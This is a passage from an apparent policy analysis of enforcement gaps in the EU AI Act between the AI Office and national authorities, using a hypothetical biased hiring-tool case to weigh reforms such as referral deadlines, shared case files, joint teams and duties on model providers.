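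That is right about decisions on a model provider's own duties, but too optimistic about a fault that first appears in someone else's product. The AI Office can demand records from the US company, but the Portuguese authority is better placed to get the CVs and the tool's instructions. Someone has to combine the two sets of evidence, and experience with the GDPR shows that this can take a long time when there is no deadline.

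A better argument for a central office is that a model company can't get a friendlier supervisor by moving its European headquarters, because the AI Office is responsible for the whole EU.

In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS accepted that centralising supervision would help for AI systems built on the same provider's model and for AI systems on platforms. Their main worry was that the AI Office might choose not to act. The final law guarantees national authorities only an answer from the Office, which may still decline to act.

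Gardhouse and colleagues point out that, after a serious incident, the Act requires national authorities to respond if a high-risk system is involved but leaves action against a model to the Commission's discretion. They also note that EU-level enforcement depends on national help. For instance, if a company obstructs an inspection of a system built by the same provider as its underlying model, the national authority must assist the AI Office and, where appropriate, call the police.

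The AI Office's place in the Commission adds a political risk, because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading model companies are based. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) describe the office in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* as a "quasi-agency" with some freedom in its daily work but no legal independence. They say its position mainly reflects a wish for coordination and coherent policy.

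There is some evidence that trade can affect enforcement. In September 2025, the Commission postponed a €2.95 billion competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected, according to press reports. It imposed the fine a few days later, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. After the fine on X that December, the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA.

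In both cases the Commission went ahead after pressure and a short delay. But outsiders can see a late fine more easily than an investigation that never starts. During a tariff dispute, it would be easy not to investigate a small gender bias in hiring software.

Neither a national authority nor a central office is clearly safer from influence. The Irish authority had the legal independence that the AI Office lacks, and critics still accused it of leniency. Central supervision removes the host state's incentive to be lenient with its companies, but it makes the supervision of every model depend on one institution's priorities.

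The GDPR record therefore suggests different problems depending on who provides the AI system. For a model company's own product, the risk is a backlog of cases in Brussels, similar to the one in Dublin. For a third-party system, the more likely problem is that the national authority protects people from that one product while its request about the model goes unanswered. A long dispute over a draft decision is unlikely in such cases.

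### A deadline for every referral

The easiest way to reduce that time gap would be to also apply the four-month limit in Article 75(2a) to requests about models under Article 88(2). In the stalled version of the hiring case, the Portuguese authority would then have had an answer by 15 March 2029, whereas under the current law it could still be waiting in April.

Under the DSA, a national authority that suspects a platform based in another member state of breaking the rules can ask that country's authority to assess the matter. The home authority must normally send its assessment within two months and explain what it has done or plans to do. If it does not reply, or if the board of national DSA authorities disagrees with its assessment or measures, the board can refer the case to the Commission.

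Missing a deadline should also have a consequence. The agreed text of the GDPR's new procedural regulation (Council of the European Union, 2025) allows an authority that has warned of a need to act to take temporary measures in its own country once the lead authority misses its extended deadline. The AI Act could include the same rule for AI systems built on their provider's own model. Spain could then restrict a chatbot for three months if the AI Office had not answered in time, which would address much of the EDPB and EDPS's concern.

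The same fallback of temporary national restrictions would be riskier for AI models. National authorities lack the evidence and often the expertise to assess them, and 27 temporary restrictions on one model would defeat the purpose of central supervision. A duty to publish unanswered requests would be a milder sanction.

The main drawback is the extra work for the AI Office. If each of the 27 member states sent one request a month, the office would receive 324 a year, or nine for each of the 36 people in its evaluation unit. Some requests would need weeks of testing. An overworked office might meet the deadline by sending standard refusals.

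There is no evidence yet on how well deadlines work in data protection, because the GDPR's new timetable does not start until April 2027. EDRi called an overall time limit a meaningful step forward, but thought lead authorities would keep too much discretion.

A deadline would not close the remedy gap, because the Commission could reply on time, and correctly, that the US company's biased model breaks no rule.

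### A shared case file and notice to the country of harm

A shared file would help most with the information gap. The GDPR's electronic cooperation file is a useful starting point. It came from Parliament's position, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*. That file follows a single case, but an AI version would also need to link cases by model, so that a complaint about a hiring tool in Lisbon appeared beside one about a different tool in Warsaw that used the same version of the model.

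The Commission could begin without changing the law. It has already drafted a template for reporting serious incidents, and could ensure that the final form has fields for the model's name, its version and the date of the decision. Filling these in would take companies a few minutes per report, though many downstream firms would first have to start recording which version they used.

A full file would be more expensive and harder to protect. It might hold trade secrets, test results and details of security flaws, and each additional authority with access would increase the risk of a leak. As a compromise, every authority could see a short entry, but only those working on a related case could open the documents.

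The software that authorities use to share information also matters. Zhou reports that most data protection authorities considered the EU's existing system unfit for the volume of GDPR complaints and were unsure what they were supposed to share through it.

Companies' lawyers would also want to see the shared file. In same-provider cases, Article 75d already excludes correspondence between the AI Office and national authorities from what companies can see, so officials could share early suspicions fairly freely. Article 75a is less helpful because it limits the use of information collected under it to the purposes of the AI Act. A shared file would therefore need a clear rule on when an equality body could use that information in a discrimination case.

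Notifying the country where people were harmed would be simpler. When the same company provides both the model and the application, the AI Office now sends incident reports, copies of its information requests and notice of its inspections to the country where the company or its representative is based. Legislators could amend each provision so that the country where the harm occurred also receives this information, with almost no extra work.

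A company may not know where the harm occurred. Months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, the Commission was still asking where in the EU the incidents had had effects. In such cases the AI Office could notify all 27 single points of contact and let each country check for itself.

Equality bodies need a similar rule. The EDPB and EDPS asked for a workable procedure for sharing documents across borders. The final Article 77 requires authorities to cooperate and provide access without undue delay, but it does not set out how a Spanish equality body would obtain a file from the Portuguese authority.

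### Joint teams, and how banks' suppliers are supervised

An authority that receives notice and shared documents may still lack staff who can test a model. In the hiring case, a joint team could carry out the replay. Portuguese investigators would supply the CVs and instructions, and AI Office staff would obtain the old and new versions of the model.

Under the AI Omnibus, Article 75a(7) lets the AI Office appoint investigators from national authorities, if those authorities agree, and requires it to share their findings with the relevant countries. But this covers only systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. It does not provide for a joint team to investigate a model that causes harm in another company's product, where the evidence is most split up.

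Banking supervisors already work this way. Since 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks through joint teams of its own and national staff. The head of a team usually comes from a different country than the bank, which reduces the risk that supervisors will favor a major bank from their own country.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is an even closer comparison. Many banks and insurers depend on the same cloud companies, just as many hiring tools may depend on the same model. Under DORA, one of the three EU financial authorities becomes the *lead overseer* of each critical technology supplier, while national authorities and the ECB continue to supervise the financial firms that use it. The overseer's examination team includes staff from the authorities that supervise those firms.

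DORA's approach could also help narrow the remedy gap. The lead overseer can demand information from a supplier and inspect it, but can only recommend changes to the service. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't. If the risk remains, the customers' supervisors can, as a last resort, require those customers to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts.

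In the earlier hiring example, the AI Office would recommend that the US company correct the bias. If the company refused, national authorities could together require the makers of all 41 tools to stop using that version of its model for hiring until each had shown that its tool was safe. The threat of losing every hiring customer at once would put much more pressure on the US company than a Portuguese order against one small firm.

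The drawback of this approach is that it puts pressure on the US company by harming its customers. Firms that could not switch models would lose sales over a fault they did not cause, even though some of their tools might work properly. There is also little evidence of how well the approach works, because the EU authorities designated the first 19 critical suppliers only in November 2025.

A small national authority may have only one person who understands language models, and sending that person to Brussels for six months to work on a joint team would leave nobody to handle complaints at home. The AI Office would therefore do better to reserve joint teams for faults that appear in several countries.

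### A binding dispute procedure

The GDPR has a procedure for disputes over which authority should lead. Under the new regulation, an authority presumed to be the lead must confirm its role within a fixed period or refer a disagreement to the EDPB. If it does neither, the authority that received the complaint must make the referral. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure, even though whether an authority has exclusive competence can depend on a shareholder agreement or on the meaning of "integrated".

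A rule for those disputes would mostly reduce delay. It could require the AI Office and the national authority to decide within six weeks which of them is competent, and name one of them to preserve evidence in the meantime. It could also provide that a mistake about competence does not invalidate evidence collected in good faith. The rule would add little burden, since few cases are likely to be that unclear.

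It would be much harder to give someone the power to overrule the AI Office when it refuses to act. In GDPR disputes, the EDPB can overrule the lead authority on the question it decides. Under the DSA, the Commission can review a case referred by the board of national authorities. Neither solution works when the Commission itself is a party to the dispute.

The most obvious candidate is the AI Board, but its members represent the member states' governments, so it would not be more independent than the Commission. Giving it the power to bind the Commission would also probably face a legal challenge. National officials on such boards can also be reluctant to criticise one another. In 2019, the national supervisors on the European Banking Authority's board voted down a proposed finding against the Danish and Estonian authorities over money laundering at Danske Bank.

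A weaker version seems more realistic. If a majority of the AI Board disagreed with a refusal to investigate, the AI Office would have to reconsider within two months and publish its reasons, leaving out trade secrets. This would make it harder for the Office to drop a case quietly for political reasons, though it could still decline to investigate.

### Minimum reliability duties for every model

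None of the changes discussed so far would make bias in a model a breach of the rules. The AI Office could order the US company to fix the model itself only if model providers were given new duties or the Commission's existing powers were read more broadly.

A general duty to make models reliable and fair would be hard to enforce. Karvonen and Marks found bias that appeared only when the instructions included realistic details about an employer, and a model provider can't test every combination of such details. Gardhouse and colleagues note that even the technical standard for high-risk systems specifies how to measure accuracy but not how accurate a system must be. An accuracy threshold would be even harder to justify for a model with thousands of uses.

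Legislators could instead regulate what a provider does when it changes a model or learns of a fault:

- tell business customers before an update that could affect their products
- keep the replaced version for a year, so that authorities can test it
- investigate when an authority shows that an update probably caused a breach in a customer's product
- correct a confirmed fault within a reasonable time, or block the affected use

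Keeping old versions would help close the information gap, and the duty to correct a confirmed fault would close much of the remedy gap. In the hiring case, the AI Office would need the replay, which the Portuguese firm or a joint team could provide, and a finding that the tool broke the high-risk rules. It would not need to prove a systemic risk.

Storing the old parameters would cost a large provider little, because it would not have to keep offering them to customers. Corrections would be expensive. A change that removes one bias can make the model worse at something else, and providers would have to investigate complaints that turned out to concern a customer's own instructions. Requiring an authority's finding would filter out many of these complaints.

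Small developers and open-weight models would need different treatment. The developer of an open-weight model cannot update copies that others have already downloaded, so it could only be required to publish a warning and a corrected release. Legislators would also have to decide whether a provider could avoid the duty by telling customers not to use its model for hiring. Many providers would add that sentence to their terms of service if it were enough.

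### Full centralisation, and the American alternative

The most drastic change would be to put all applications built on general-purpose models under the AI Office. This would remove disputes over systems whose model and application come from the same provider, and let one authority collect evidence about both the model and the application. It would not close the remedy gap, because the AI Office would still need to identify a rule that the model had broken.

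Having the AI Office supervise applications as well as models would have major drawbacks. The Office would have to supervise small firms in 24 official languages and compete for specialists with employers that pay far more. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, its senior technical staff earn the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The Office would still need national authorities to help with inspections, and a political decision in Brussels could then delay cases about applications as well as models.

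The ECB's role in bank supervision could be a precedent for partial centralisation. National authorities supervise smaller banks in the euro area, but the ECB can take over a bank's supervision when that is necessary for consistent standards. The AI Office could have a similar power to take over third-party cases when the same model appeared to cause harm in, say, three or more countries, while national authorities would handle the rest.

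Banking also shows that centralising one kind of supervision can leave a gap in another. The ECB supervised the finances of the Latvian bank ABLV, while national authorities were still responsible for preventing money laundering. In February 2018, the US Treasury accused ABLV of large-scale money laundering. Customers withdrew their money, and ten days later the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The EU has since created an anti-money-laundering authority, which is due to supervise some high-risk institutions directly from 2028. If the AI Office took over the supervision of hiring tools, national bodies and courts would still handle employers' conduct and discrimination claims.

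Legislators could reduce the political risk by moving the AI Office's enforcement work to an independent EU agency. The agency would need its own budget and staff, and EU case law limits how much discretion legislators can delegate to such an agency. It would take years to set up, so it could not help with the first high-risk cases after December 2027.

The United States may end up dividing authority between central and local regulators differently. California and New York already have laws for large AI developers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these laws apply based on who the developer is rather than on a particular model or system, and that they may miss risks from smaller companies. Members of Congress have proposed a federal regulator for advanced AI. If Congress created one without overriding state law, a state could still act against a developer under its own law when the federal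 regulator did nothing. National authorities in the EU generally can't do this under the AI Act's rules on models. However, a company could then face several sets of rules and investigations over the same model.
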